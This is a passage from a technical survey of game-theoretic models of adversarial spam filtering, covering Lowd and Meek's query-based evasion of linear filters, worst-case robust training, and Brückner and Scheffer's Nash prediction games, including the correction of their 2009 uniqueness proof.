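The cause is the small set of words that the spammer adds. Suppose a word occurs in 12.5% of legitimate mail and 5% of spam, so its log odds are about −0.9, and in one round the spammer adds it to 90% of its messages. The adversary-aware filter catches most of these and labels them as spam, so the word's log odds rise to about +2.0 in the next naive Bayes model. The spammer then avoids the word and adds others. Because the spammer starts from its original messages each round, the first word drops back to 5% of spam, its log odds become negative again, and in the following round it becomes one of the best words to add.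 (The paper says that the word acquires "a high" log odds here, but the argument only works if it is low.) The spammer therefore alternates between two sets of words, and the payoff presumably alternates because one set hides spam better than the other.

The oscillation depends partly on how the players learn. Each new model uses only the latest round of mail, so when a word becomes useful again, the model has no record of how spammers used it two rounds earlier. A provider that trained on several rounds of mail together would have seen both sets of words in spam, which might damp the swings.

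Another reason lies in the game itself. If every fixed filter has some disguise that beats it, and every fixed disguise has some filter that beats it, then players who keep replying to each other's last move will cycle. Dritsoula and colleagues later computed all the Nash equilibria of a related game, in which the defender may choose any classifier and the attacker keeps its gain from an attack even if the defender detects it. They found that the defender must randomize among a small number of simple rules, each of which sets a threshold on the attacker's potential gain. The attacker imitates the distribution of normal behaviour, but only across the patterns that bring it the largest gains.

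## 2005 to 2010: objections and rival models

The spammer in the 2004 model knows the filter completely. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called this unrealistic and worked out how well a spammer could do by sending test messages and seeing which ones arrive.

### Evasion by trial and error

Their attacker can submit any message it likes, but it learns only whether the filter blocks or delivers it. It starts with one message of each kind. It also has an ideal message $x^a$, the spam it would send if there were no filter, and every departure from that ideal costs something:

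$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^a|$$

Here $a_i$ is the penalty for changing feature $i$ by one unit. Removing the product's name from a sales pitch would have a high penalty, and removing most other words a low one.

The usual goal in learning theory is to learn a copy of the classifier that is right about most inputs, but a spammer needs only one low-cost message that gets through. In Lowd and Meek's model, the attacker therefore succeeds by finding a message that the filter delivers and that has the lowest cost of any such message or, in a weaker version, at most $k$ times that cost. The number of test messages may grow only polynomially with the number of features and the lengths of the filter's description and the two starting messages.

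Some filters resist this kind of attack. For example, if a filter delivers only two possible messages, an attacker that starts with the one less useful to it can find the other only by luck or by trying exponentially many candidates. Linear filters are much easier to attack.

If the features are continuous, the attacker takes the blocked message and changes its features one by one to the values in the delivered message. When the filter's decision flips, the feature changed last must have a nonzero weight. The attacker adjusts that feature until the message is almost exactly at the threshold, then moves it one unit further to lower the score. Starting from this new message each time, the attacker changes one other feature until the filter blocks the message. A feature that has to move four units has a quarter of the weight of the feature used to reach the threshold, and one that has to move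 half a unit has twice that weight. To find each distance, the attacker doubles its step until the decision flips and then repeatedly halves the interval, so it needs few tests per feature.

Once the attacker knows the weights, it changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, since changing any other feature would lower the score less for the same cost. Lowd and Meek prove that, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, the attacker can get within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ of the minimum cost with polynomially many tests.

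Words are harder because the attacker can only add or remove them, not vary them by degrees. Even deciding whether a given word ever affects the outcome is NP-complete. Suppose that word has a weight between 0 and 1, while the other weights and the threshold are whole numbers. Adding the word can then change the decision only for a message whose other weights sum exactly to the threshold. Deciding whether such a message exists is the subset-sum problem, a standard NP-complete problem.

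The attacker can still find a disguise that needs few changes without knowing which words matter. If all changes count equally, it can start from the delivered message and list every difference from its ideal spam. It undoes any difference that isn't needed to get past the filter, then tries to replace any two differences with a single new one. When neither step works any more, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes.

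A small case shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose the ideal spam scores 12 above the threshold and the best disguise needs three changes. At least one of those three must lower the score by 4 or more. Now suppose the attacker is stuck with seven changes, all of them necessary. Any six of them must lower the score by less than 12, or the seventh would be unnecessary. Split those six into three pairs, and at least one pair lowers the score by less than 4. The attacker can swap that pair for the single change worth 4, so it was not stuck after all. (The full proof also covers the case in which the message already contains that change.)

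Lowd and Meek tried an optimized version of this procedure on their two filters, which they had trained on Hotmail messages using almost 290,000 yes-or-no features. The attacker could change only words from a list that a spammer might plausibly guess. It made 1,000 attempts for each combination of filter and list, and the table gives the medians.

| Filter | Words the attacker could use | Changes to the message | Cost relative to the minimum | Test messages |
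|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 most frequent | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 at random | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 |
| Logistic regression | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 |
| Logistic regression | 1,000 most frequent | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 |
| Logistic regression | 1,000 at random | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 |

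No disguise cost more than 1.5 times the minimum, although the theorem allows 2. But the table excludes the 16.3% of attempts against naive Bayes and 27.6% against logistic regression in which the attacker never found a first word that flipped the decision. Lowd and Meek thought that a real attacker could get around this by starting from a different pair of messages. The number of tests is a bigger obstacle, since a provider might well notice an account that receives 9,000 near-identical spams. But Lowd and Meek had designed the procedure to be easy to analyze, and an attacker with some knowledge of ordinary mail needs far fewer tests.

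The objection does only limited damage to the 2004 filter. The probing attacker ends up with a disguise in which every change is necessary, and Dalvi and colleagues' filter checks for this trait. It would therefore still tend to catch a spammer who had probed plain naive Bayes. Neither theorem applies to a spammer who probes the 2004 filter itself, because that filter is not linear. Both theorems also assume that the filter stays the same throughout the tests, and Lowd and Meek left open whether what an attacker learns is still useful after the provider retrains the filter.

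### Leaving out the spammer's costs

The 2004 filter also needs the spammer's payoffs and costs, which the experimenters had simply set to round numbers. Another line of work, which began before 2004, does without them. The provider specifies how far the data might change and trains the filter against the most damaging change within those limits:

$$\min_w \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x'_i \in S_i} \ell(w, x'_i, y_i)$$

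Here $\ell$ is the provider's loss on one message, and the perturbation set $S_i$ contains every version of message $i$ that the adversary may produce. The game is zero-sum because the adversary is assumed to want to maximize the provider's loss.

A linear filter separates spam from legitimate mail with a flat boundary. Worst-case training tries to put the whole set $S_i$ on the correct side of that boundary, rather than just the message itself as in ordinary training. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) traces the version with boxes, in which each feature may vary within an interval, to a 2003 report by Laurent El Ghaoui and colleagues. If feature $j$ can move by up to $r_j$, the adversary can lower a spam's score by as much as $\sum_j r_j |w_j|$, so the spam has to clear the threshold by at least that much to be caught.

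Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues (2002), in *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification*, fix only the mean and covariance of each class and minimize the largest error probability that any distribution with those values could produce. Geometrically, an ellipsoid surrounds the mean of each class and is wider in the directions where the class varies more. The two ellipsoids grow at the same rate until they touch, and the boundary passes between them at that point.

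Other versions limit the kind of change the adversary can make. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) lets the adversary delete features, and tests the method on spam and handwritten digits. Suppose a spam contains three words and the threshold is 2. One filter gives the words weights of 4, 0.5 and 0.5, and another gives each word 5/3, so both score the spam at 5. If the spammer deletes the most incriminating word, the score falls to 1 under the first filter, which delivers the message, and to 3.3 under the second, which still blocks it. Ordinary regularization also spreads weight across features, but Globerson and Roweis considered it too generic because it ignores which deletions would do the most harm in a given task. Their guarantee covers only deletions, so it doesn't apply to a spammer who adds words typical of legitimate mail.

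Choon Hui Teo and colleagues (2007) allowed more general transformations, in a method that Brückner and Scheffer call the support vector machine for invariances. Training can alternate between finding the worst permitted version of every example under the current weights and adjusting the weights.

Critics called this approach too pessimistic. Brückner and Scheffer point out that a fraudster who wants to profit from stolen account details is not trying to minimize the provider's accuracy, and that a provider who assumes otherwise may do worse than it could have. In the two-filter game from earlier, a provider preparing for the worst picks the strict filter, whose lowest payoff is 2, over the lenient one, whose lowest payoff is 1, and so misses the payoff of 3 it could have had by committing to the lenient one.

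The ellipsoid model shows how large the gap can be. If only a class's mean and covariance are known, a classical inequality puts the worst-case error at $1/(1+d^2)$, where $d$ is the number of standard deviations between the mean and the boundary. At three standard deviations that is 10%, compared with about 0.13% if the scores were normally distributed. The model also assumes the worst case for legitimate mail, although most people who write it are not trying to defeat a filter.

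In return, the provider doesn't have to guess anyone's motives. Lanckriet and colleagues assume nothing about the two distributions beyond their means and covariances. The 2004 filter can miss a spam message because its sender added one more word than necessary, whereas a filter trained against all additions of up to four words has already allowed for that message, whatever the sender's reason. But in a worst-case model the provider still has to choose the size of $S_i$, and choosing four words or forty is a guess about how much spammers are willing to change. The 2004 model derived this limit from the spammer's payoffs and costs.

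### Looking for a stable state

Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game never reached a stable state. In *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton argued that such a contest could stabilize because both sides lose something by continuing to adapt. A spammer who keeps altering its messages earns less from each one, and a provider who keeps tightening its filter blocks more legitimate mail.

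Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, give the example of malware that sends spam from infected computers. A detector flags any machine that sends more than a certain number of emails a day. The malware's author cuts the volume to stay under the limit, and the provider lowers the limit. Eventually a lower limit would flag too many uninfected machines, and a lower volume would earn the malware's author too little, so both stop making changes.

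In their model the spammer moves first, choosing a transformation $T$ that changes the distribution of spam from $f$ to $f_T$. The provider sees the new spam and trains the best filter against it, which delivers every message in some region $D(T)$. The spammer foresees this and picks the $T$ that maximizes its gain

$$G(T) = \int_{D(T)} r(T,x)\, f_T(x)\, dx$$

where $r(T,x)$ is the profit from a delivered message $x$, which shrinks as the transformation becomes more drastic. Since the region $D(T)$ itself depends on $T$, there is usually no formula for the maximum.

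Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues estimate the gain by Monte Carlo integration. They draw a large sample of transformed spam, retrain the filter, and average the profit over the sample, counting blocked messages as zero. They look for the best $T$ by simulated annealing, a random search that moves to a nearby transformation if it is better and sometimes even if it is worse, to escape local peaks. It accepts a worse one with probability $\exp(\Delta G/\tau)$, where $\Delta G$ is the (negative) change in gain and $\tau$ is a temperature that the program gradually lowers. Every step requires a new filter and a new sample, and the search took so long that for their main single-feature simulations they tried a fine grid of transformations instead. For several features they proposed a shortcut that treats each one separately. In a test with two independent features, the shortcut multiplied them by 3.6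 and 2.3, compared with 3.7 and 2.1 in the exact solution, and the spammer's gain was about 2% lower.

One of the single-feature simulations had legitimate items centred at 5 and bad ones at 1, with little overlap. The best filter initially misclassified 0.22% of all items. When the adversary could rescale its items with little or no penalty, the error at equilibrium was about 20%, even though the filter was retrained optimally. The error fell back towards its initial value only once the penalty was well above a threshold.

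It is easier to see why the spammer stops when features are yes-or-no. Suppose 80% of mail is spam, and a suspicious feature occurs in 80% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail. Blocking a legitimate message is three times as bad for the provider as delivering a spam. The spammer removes the feature from a share $T$ of the spam that has it. At $T = 19/32$, or about 59%, spam without the feature makes up 0.54 of all mail. Legitimate mail without it makes up 0.18, which is also 0.54 when weighted by three. If the spammer removed the feature from any more spam, the provider's best reply would be to block everything, so the spammer stops there, with 67.5% of its spam getting through. If blocking a legitimate message is instead six times as bad as delivering a spam, the equilibrium is at $T = 13/16$, where the feature has become useless and the provider delivers everything.

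Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues intended the model to help providers judge a feature by its performance at equilibrium before investing in it, because a feature that works well at first may be worthless after spammers adapt. The earlier paper draws the same lesson from practice. It notes that spammers can easily change the words in an email, whereas checking the sender's IP address and blocking the port that infected home computers use to send mail had cut the share of spam in 2005.

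It is less clear that the equilibrium is stable. Kantarcioglu and colleagues state without proof a theorem that neither side will change its strategy once the game reaches this point. In the yes-or-no example, the filter at equilibrium blocks only messages that contain the feature. With the paper's profit function, the spammer's gain would rise from about 1.2 to 1.4 if it removed the feature from all its spam and the filter stayed the same. It doesn't do this only because it expects the provider to retrain and block everything. That restraint is plausible for the single spammer in the model, but in a market of many spammers, each would bear only a small part of the consequences of removing the feature and would have little reason to hold back.

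### Who moves first

Wei Liu and Sanjay Chawla published another model in 2009 in which the spammer leads and the provider follows. This order seems odd for email because the filter is usually in place first, but Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues defend it by arguing that the provider chooses its initial features and classifier type before the game starts. The game describes the next stage, in which spammers change their messages and the provider adjusts the weights after seeing the new spam. The order suits a provider that retrains quickly and a spammer that changes its campaign slowly and so must face the retrained filter.

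Brückner and Scheffer rejected having the spammer move first, because the spammer would then reveal how future mail will differ from past mail before the provider has to commit to a filter. The provider would face an ordinary learning problem on the altered data, which in their view "contradicts the intuition of an adversarial model-building problem". They let the provider lead instead, because a real provider has to choose its filter's weights before the next wave of spam arrives, and spammers can test messages against the filter in the meantime.

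Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues had acknowledged that the provider's task becomes ordinary learning once the spammer's transformation is fixed. They wanted to know which transformation a spammer would choose. Having the spammer move first is defensible for judging features over years of retraining, but it is much less useful to a provider that needs a filter for tomorrow's mail.

The order of moves also affects the result in the two-filter game. A spammer who commits first knows that the provider will respond to either kind of spam with the strict filter, so it disguises its messages. The provider then gets a payoff of 2, instead of the 3 it can get by moving first.

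## 2009 to 2012: Nash prediction games and when their equilibrium is unique

A provider that moves first has to assume that spammers can study its filter. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, thought this assumption usually too pessimistic, because email providers don't publish full descriptions of their filters and credit card companies don't publish their fraud checks. In their model, which they call a Nash prediction game, the provider picks a filter and the spammer picks a way of rewriting mail, and neither sees the other's choice. Brückner and Scheffer had introduced the model in 2009 in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, where they believed they had proved that such a game has exactly one equilibrium under mild conditions. The proof was wrong, and most of the theory in the 2012 paper repairs it.

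### Two cost functions

The provider has $n$ old messages $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with labels $y_i$, which are $+1$ for spam and $-1$ for legitimate mail. It chooses the weights $w$ of a linear filter that blocks a message when its score $w \cdot x$ is above zero. The adversary chooses an altered version $x'_i$ of each message. Each player wants to minimize its own cost:

$$\theta_{-1}(w, x') = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{-1,i}\,\ell_{-1}(w \cdot x'_i,\, y_i) + \rho_{-1}\,\Omega_{-1}(w)$$

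$$\theta_{+1}(w, x') = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{+1,i}\,\ell_{+1}(w \cdot x'_i,\, y_i) + \rho_{+1}\,\Omega_{+1}(x, x')$$

The subscript $-1$ marks the learner and $+1$ the adversary. The 2009 paper reverses these subscripts. The loss $\ell_{-1}(z, y)$ is what the provider loses when a message of class $y$ gets the score $z$, and $\ell_{+1}(z,y)$ is what the adversary loses. The positive weights $c_{-1,i}$ and $c_{+1,i}$ measure how much message $i$ matters to each player, and each player's weights add up to one. A provider might give legitimate mail a high weight, or weight spam by file size because undetected spam takes up storage.

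The second term in each cost is a regularizer. In the versions that Brückner and colleagues worked out fully, these are

$$\Omega_{-1}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2, \qquad \Omega_{+1}(x, x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tfrac{1}{2}\|x'_i - x_i\|^2$$

The learner's regularizer discourages large weights. The adversary's regularizer is the transformation cost, half the squared distance between the old and new versions of a message, averaged over all messages. The numbers $\rho_{-1}$ and $\rho_{+1}$ set how heavily each regularizer counts. When $\rho_{+1}$ is large, the adversary barely changes the messages.

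Both players care about future mail, but nobody knows its distribution, so the sums run over the old mail as the adversary would have rewritten it.

The squared distance is a crude measure of what a spammer gives up. If each feature records whether a word is present, removing the product's name carries the same penalty as removing "the", whereas the 2004 model and Lowd and Meek's set a separate penalty for each feature. The theory allows a separate penalty for each word here too. The model also lets the adversary remove a fraction of a word. Because the distance is squared, removing half of each of two words that raise the spam score equally lowers the score as much as removing one of them completely, at half the penalty. The modelled spammer therefore spreads small changes over many words, which nobody can do in an actual email.

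### One player for all senders

The adversary in these formulas rewrites legitimate mail as well as spam. In the 2009 experiments only spam could change, but the 2012 paper treats all senders as a single player. In his doctoral thesis, *Prediction Games*, Brückner (2012) defends this by arguing that senders don't compete with one another. They all want their mail delivered, and honest senders lose something when the filter blocks it, just as spammers do. The weights $c_{+1,i}$ can reflect how much delivery matters to each sender.

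Treating thousands of senders as one player changes little in this game. Once the filter is fixed, the adversary's objective is a sum with one term per message, so the merged player minimizes it by choosing the best version of each message separately. Separate senders who took the filter as given would do the same. This would not hold if spammers competed, for example because a reader who has seen ten advertisements for pills ignores the eleventh.

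Brückner treats the contest as a sequence of one-shot games, in which each side can use what it saw in earlier rounds but minimizes only its current cost. In a repeated game, a player may accept a bad round to gain an advantage later. He thinks this implausible for spammers, who typically rent networks of hijacked computers to send a batch and want to profit from each campaign, and for providers, who can't let a filter fail today to improve it next year. He adds the practical reason that testing a strategy for the repeated game would require several rounds against a real spammer.

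### A game with one message

The smallest version of the game has one spam message with one feature, $x = 1$, which could stand for how hard the message pushes its product. Let both regularization weights be 1, and let both players use the logistic loss, a smooth penalty that is near zero for a score well on the side the player wants and grows almost in proportion to the score on the other side. The costs are

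$$\theta_{-1} = \log(1 + e^{-w x'}) + \tfrac{1}{2}w^2, \qquad \theta_{+1} = \log(1 + e^{w x'}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x' - 1)^2$$

A provider that ignores the spammer sets $x' = 1$ and minimizes its cost over $w$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $w = 1/(1 + e^{w})$, so $w \approx 0.401$.

At a Nash equilibrium both derivatives are zero at the same time:

$$w = \frac{x'}{1 + e^{w x'}}, \qquad x' = 1 - \frac{w}{1 + e^{-w x'}}$$

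The solution is $w \approx 0.346$ and $x' \approx 0.803$. Substituting these values gives a score $wx'$ of 0.278, and $e^{0.278} \approx 1.320$. The right-hand side of the first equation is therefore $0.803/2.320 \approx 0.346$, and that of the second is $1 - 0.346 \times 0.569 \approx 0.803$.

The provider puts less weight on the feature because it expects the spammer to tone it down. The gain is small. A provider that ignores the spammer expects a cost of 0.593, but the spammer's best reply to its filter moves the message to 0.769 and raises the cost to 0.631, compared with 0.624 at the equilibrium. If the players start from $w = 0.401$ and keep replying to each other, the filter's weight goes to 0.335, 0.348 and 0.346, so this contest converges, whereas the 2004 one oscillated. A provider that could commit to its filter first would choose an even smaller weight.

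In this example, the smooth loss also leads the spammer to spend effort on a rewrite that doesn't get the message delivered, since the altered message still has a positive score and the filter blocks it. The spammer in the 2004 model would have either changed the message enough to get it delivered or left it alone. Brückner and colleagues note that the natural loss for a spammer is 1 for a blocked message and 0 for a delivered one, but that function jumps at the threshold and their theorems need smooth, convex losses. With the logistic loss, the spammer gains a little whenever the score falls, on either side of the threshold.

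### The same game with three equilibria

Now keep the message and the losses but set $\rho_{-1} = 0.0001$ and $\rho_{+1} = 40$, so that large filter weights cost almost nothing and rewriting is expensive. Both equations still have to hold, with the regularization weights included:

$$\rho_{-1}\,w = \frac{x'}{1 + e^{w x'}}, \qquad \rho_{+1}(1 - x') = \frac{w}{1 + e^{-w x'}}$$

This time there are three solutions. In one, the filter's weight is 8.7 and the spammer lowers the feature to 0.783. In another, the weight is 52.4 and the spammer lowers the feature to 0.021. The third lies between them, with a weight of 39.1 and a feature value of 0.074. The table gives the costs for the four combinations of the players' strategies from the two outer solutions, with the provider's cost first.

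| | Message at 0.783 | Message at 0.021 |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter weight 8.7** | 0.005, 7.7 | 0.61, 20.0 |
| **Filter weight 52.4** | 0.14, 41.9 | 0.43, 20.6 |

The top left and bottom right cells are equilibria. If the provider plays its part of the first and the spammer plays its part of the second, the provider's cost is 0.61, higher than in either equilibrium. In the opposite mismatch, the spammer's cost is 41.9, about twice its cost in the worse equilibrium. An equilibrium strategy is a good choice only against an opponent who plays the same equilibrium, and nothing ensures that the players will choose the same one when they move at the same time and cannot communicate. Brückner and Scheffer warned in 2009 that such a mismatch can leave a player with a higher cost than planning for the worst case would have.

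In this example both players do better at the first equilibrium, so two well-informed players might both expect it. But players who reach an equilibrium by replying to each other's last move stay near whichever outer equilibrium they started close to. In other games the two sides may prefer different equilibria. For this reason Brückner and colleagues list four conditions that make equilibrium play rational: the players move simultaneously, they know both cost functions and all the possible moves, they minimize their own costs, and the equilibrium is unique. The 2009 paper adds that even when the equilibrium is unique, its filter may do worse than a worst-case filter against a spammer who will accept a loss in order to hurt the provider.

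### Why the 2009 proof failed

The 2009 theorem had weak conditions. It required convex, twice differentiable losses that move in opposite directions as the score rises, strictly convex regularizers, and closed, bounded, convex sets of possible moves. According to the theorem, any such game has exactly one equilibrium, however small the regularization weights.

The proof looked at a matrix that records how each player's incentives change when either player moves. If this matrix is positive definite everywhere, the equilibrium is unique. A matrix $A$ is positive definite if $v^{T}\!A\,v > 0$ for every vector $v$ other than zero. Brückner and Scheffer split theirs into a sum and argued from the eigenvalues of the parts. For symmetric matrices that works, because positive eigenvalues and positive definiteness are then the same thing, and sums of positive definite matrices are positive definite.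 But the matrix of a game is generally not symmetric. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A + B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 \\ 4 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The 2009 proof wrongly assumes that matrices with positive eigenvalues are positive definite and that their sum also has positive eigenvalues. $A$ and $B$ are counterexamples. All their eigenvalues are 1, but $A + B$ has eigenvalues 6 and $-2$. $A$ is not positive definite either, because $v = (1, -1)$ gives $v^{T}\!A\,v = -2$.

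According to the preprint of *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2011), Christian Kanzow, a mathematician at the University of Würzburg, found the flaw in 2010. Brückner thanks Kanzow in his thesis for finding it, and the two worked out the new conditions together.

The published correction says only that the proof fails, but the theorem is also false, because the one-message game with three equilibria meets all its conditions. The logistic losses are convex and smooth, one falls and the other rises with the score, both regularizers are strictly convex, and $w$ and $x'$ can be confined to intervals that contain all three solutions. Brückner and colleagues don't give this example, but readers can check it by substituting the three pairs into the two equations.

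Another theorem in the 2009 paper doesn't depend on the faulty step. It covers games in which the spammer's loss is the negative of the provider's but the two players have different regularizers, so the game as a whole isn't zero-sum. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a game has a unique equilibrium, but if it does, the provider can find it by solving a worst-case problem in which the spammer maximizes the provider's loss minus the transformation cost.

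### The corrected theorem

The 2012 paper separates the question of whether an equilibrium exists from the question of whether there is only one. For existence, it requires that

1. both losses are convex in the score and have continuous second derivatives,
2. both regularizers have continuous second derivatives and are strongly convex, which means that their curvature never falls below some positive number, and
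3. each player's set of possible moves is non-empty, closed, bounded and convex.

Each player's cost is then a continuous function with a single lowest point for any given move by the opponent, so a standard theorem of game theory guarantees at least one equilibrium. The game with three equilibria satisfies these conditions.

Uniqueness needs three further conditions. First, the two losses must have the same second derivative at every score:

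$$\frac{\partial^2 \ell_{-1}}{\partial z^2}(z, y) = \frac{\partial^2 \ell_{+1}}{\partial z^2}(z, y)$$

Second, the regularization weights must be large enough:

$$\rho_{-1}\,\rho_{+1} > \frac{\tau^2\; c_{-1}^{T} c_{+1}}{\lambda_{-1}\,\lambda_{+1}}, \qquad \tau = \sup \tfrac{1}{2}\left|\frac{\partial \ell_{-1}}{\partial z} + \frac{\partial \ell_{+1}}{\partial z}\right|$$

Here $c_{-1}^{T} c_{+1}$ is the sum over all messages of $c_{-1,i}\,c_{+1,i}$, so it is large when both players put large weights on the same few messages. $\lambda_{-1}$ and $\lambda_{+1}$ are the smallest curvatures of the two regularizers anywhere in the players' sets of moves (the smallest eigenvalues of their matrices of second derivatives). $\tau$ is half the absolute value of the sum of the two losses' slopes at the same score, maximized over all filters, messages and classes that the game allows.

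Third, for every message $i$, either both players give it the same weight, $c_{-1,i} = c_{+1,i}$, or the marginal cost of altering message $i$ doesn't depend on what the adversary does to the other messages.

The proof begins by splitting the adversary into $n$ players, one per message, which leaves the equilibria unchanged. It then uses a theorem that J. Ben Rosen published in 1965. Let $a = (w, x'_1, \dots, x'_n)$ collect everyone's moves, and let $g(a)$ collect the slope of each player's cost with respect to that player's own move, multiplied by a fixed positive number for each player. Rosen's condition is that for any two different combinations $a$ and $b$,

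$$(g(a) - g(b)) \cdot (a - b) > 0$$

Suppose $a$ and $b$ were both equilibria. At $a$, no player can lower its cost by shifting towards its move in $b$, so $g(a) \cdot (b - a) \ge 0$. At $b$, the same reasoning gives $g(b) \cdot (a - b) \ge 0$. Adding the two inequalities gives $(g(a) - g(b)) \cdot (a - b) \le 0$, which contradicts the condition, so there cannot be two equilibria.

Rosen's condition holds if the pseudo-Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of $g$, is positive definite everywhere. Brückner and colleagues assign the multiplier 1 to the learner and $c_{-1,i}/c_{+1,i}$ to message $i$, and write the pseudo-Jacobian as a sum of three matrices.

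The first contains the curvature of the losses. For a vector $v$ with one block $v_0$ for the learner and one block $v_i$ for each message, its contribution to $v^{T}\!J\,v$ is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{-1,i}\,\ell''_i\,(v_0 \cdot x'_i + v_i \cdot w)^2$$

where $\ell''_i$ is the second derivative that the two losses share at message $i$. This is never negative. The expression collapses into squares only because the two second derivatives are equal.

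The second matrix has $\rho_{-1}\lambda_{-1}$ and $\rho_{+1}\lambda_{+1}$ on the diagonal and the slopes of the losses off it, apart from the multipliers. This matrix isn't symmetric, so the proof adds it to its transpose and rescales the result before computing any eigenvalues. With $s_i$ for the sum of the two slopes at message $i$, half the smallest eigenvalue is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\rho_{-1}\lambda_{-1} + \rho_{+1}\lambda_{+1} - \sqrt{(\rho_{-1}\lambda_{-1} - \rho_{+1}\lambda_{+1})^2 + \textstyle\sum_i c_{-1,i}\,c_{+1,i}\,s_i^2}\right)$$

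This is positive exactly when $\sum_i c_{-1,i}\,c_{+1,i}\,s_i^2 < 4\rho_{-1}\rho_{+1}\lambda_{-1}\lambda_{+1}$. Since $|s_i| \le 2\tau$ for every $i$, the bound on the regularization weights guarantees this inequality.

The third matrix holds the remaining curvature of the regularizers, and the condition on separate marginal costs or equal weights keeps its contribution from being negative. $v^{T}\!J\,v$ is then the sum of two nonnegative terms and one that is always positive. Adding these terms is valid, unlike the earlier addition of eigenvalues.

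### What the conditions demand of a spammer

Brückner and colleagues call the requirement of equal second derivatives a crucial restriction. Two functions with the same second derivative differ only by a straight line, so the provider's loss determines the spammer's loss up to a straight line. With logistic losses, for example, the spammer's loss on a spam message is the provider's loss plus the score. No real spammer's gains and losses follow that formula. The condition holds because the modeller picks a matching pair of functions, and a spammer whose loss rises more steeply around the threshold than the provider's violates it. A spammer whose loss is the negative of the provider's also violates it, unless the loss is a straight line, because reversing the sign of a loss reverses its curvature.

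Because of the bound on the regularization weights, the provider's filter depends on how easily the spammer can rewrite messages. If rewriting becomes easier, $\rho_{+1}$ falls, and the provider has to raise $\rho_{-1}$ to keep the guarantee of a unique equilibrium, which shrinks the filter's weights. Brückner and colleagues consider this sensible, since a provider shouldn't rely too heavily on old mail when new mail will look very different. But the guarantee can greatly weaken the filter. In the one-message game with $\rho_{+1} = 0.1$, making the product $\rho_{-1}\rho_{+1}$ equal 1 requires $\rho_{-1} = 10$. The filter's weight at the equilibrium is then about 0.04, and the filter gives the spam message only a 51% chance of being spam.

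Honest senders make the bound stricter. With logistic losses, the two slopes partly cancel for a spam message, because the provider wants a high score and the spammer a low one, and half their sum stays below $\frac{1}{2}$. For a legitimate message both players want a low score, so the slopes add up, and half their sum approaches 1 as the filter becomes more certain that the message is spam. The same proof gives a bound a quarter as large if only spammers can alter their mail, as in the 2009 experiments. Treating all senders as one player therefore does weaken the guarantee.

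The third condition fits a spammer who edits messages one at a time. The 2012 paper describes real spammers as writing a template that thousands of hijacked computers fill in. One edit to the template changes the whole campaign at almost no extra cost, so the cost of changing one message depends on changes to the others. In that case, the theorem applies only if the provider and the spammer give each message the same weight.

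Of the conditions for an equilibrium to exist, the requirement that the set of moves be convex fits email worst, because it forces the model to allow fractions of a word. Brückner and colleagues argue that a filter built against an opponent who can use such fractions is more cautious than necessary, but less cautious than a worst-case filter.

All of these conditions are sufficient, and none is necessary. The one-message game has a single equilibrium for every value of $\rho_{+1}$ as long as $\rho_{-1}$ is at least 0.09, which allows products far below any that the theorem covers. (Combining the two equilibrium equations into one equation for the score shows this, since over the relevant range one side of it rises steadily and can equal 1 only once.)

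### Nash logistic regression and the Nash support vector machine

The 2012 paper develops two filters that meet the conditions. In Nash logistic regression, the provider's loss is $\log(1 + e^{-yz})$ and the adversary's is $\log(1 + e^{z})$ for every message, spam or legitimate. Both have the second derivative $\frac{1}{(1+e^{z})(1+e^{-z})}$. The learner's regularizer has curvature 1 and the adversary's has curvature $1/n$, and $\tau$ is below 1, so the equilibrium is unique if

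$$\rho_{-1}\,\rho_{+1} \ge n\; c_{-1}^{T} c_{+1}$$

If every message has the weight $1/n$ for both players, the right-hand side is 1. Unequal weights can raise or lower it. Suppose half the mail is spam, the provider gives each legitimate message ten times the weight of a spam, and the adversary does the reverse. The right-hand side then drops to about 0.33, because the players put most of their weight on different messages. If both give the same half of the mail ten times the weight, it rises to about 1.67.

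The equilibrium weights in Nash logistic regression depend on every training message, since the logistic loss never becomes completely flat. A support vector machine, a common type of linear classifier, uses the hinge loss $\max(0, 1 - yz)$ instead, which is exactly zero for messages well on the correct side, so those messages have no influence on the filter. But the hinge loss has a kink, and the theorem needs second derivatives. Brückner and colleagues replaced it with a loss whose corner is rounded off by a cosine:

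$$\ell(z, y) = \begin{cases} -yz & \text{if } yz < -s \\ \dfrac{s - yz}{2} - \dfrac{s}{\pi}\cos\!\left(\dfrac{\pi}{2s}\,yz\right) & \text{if } |yz| \le s \\ 0 & \text{if } yz > s \end{cases}$$

The number $s > 0$ sets the width of the rounded part. Outside it, the loss is the absolute value of the score for a misclassified message and zero for a correctly classified one. As before, the adversary uses the same function with $y = -1$ for all mail. The condition on the regularization weights is the same as for Nash logistic regression, except that their product must be strictly larger than the bound. The paper calls this model the Nash support vector machine.

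### Finding the equilibrium

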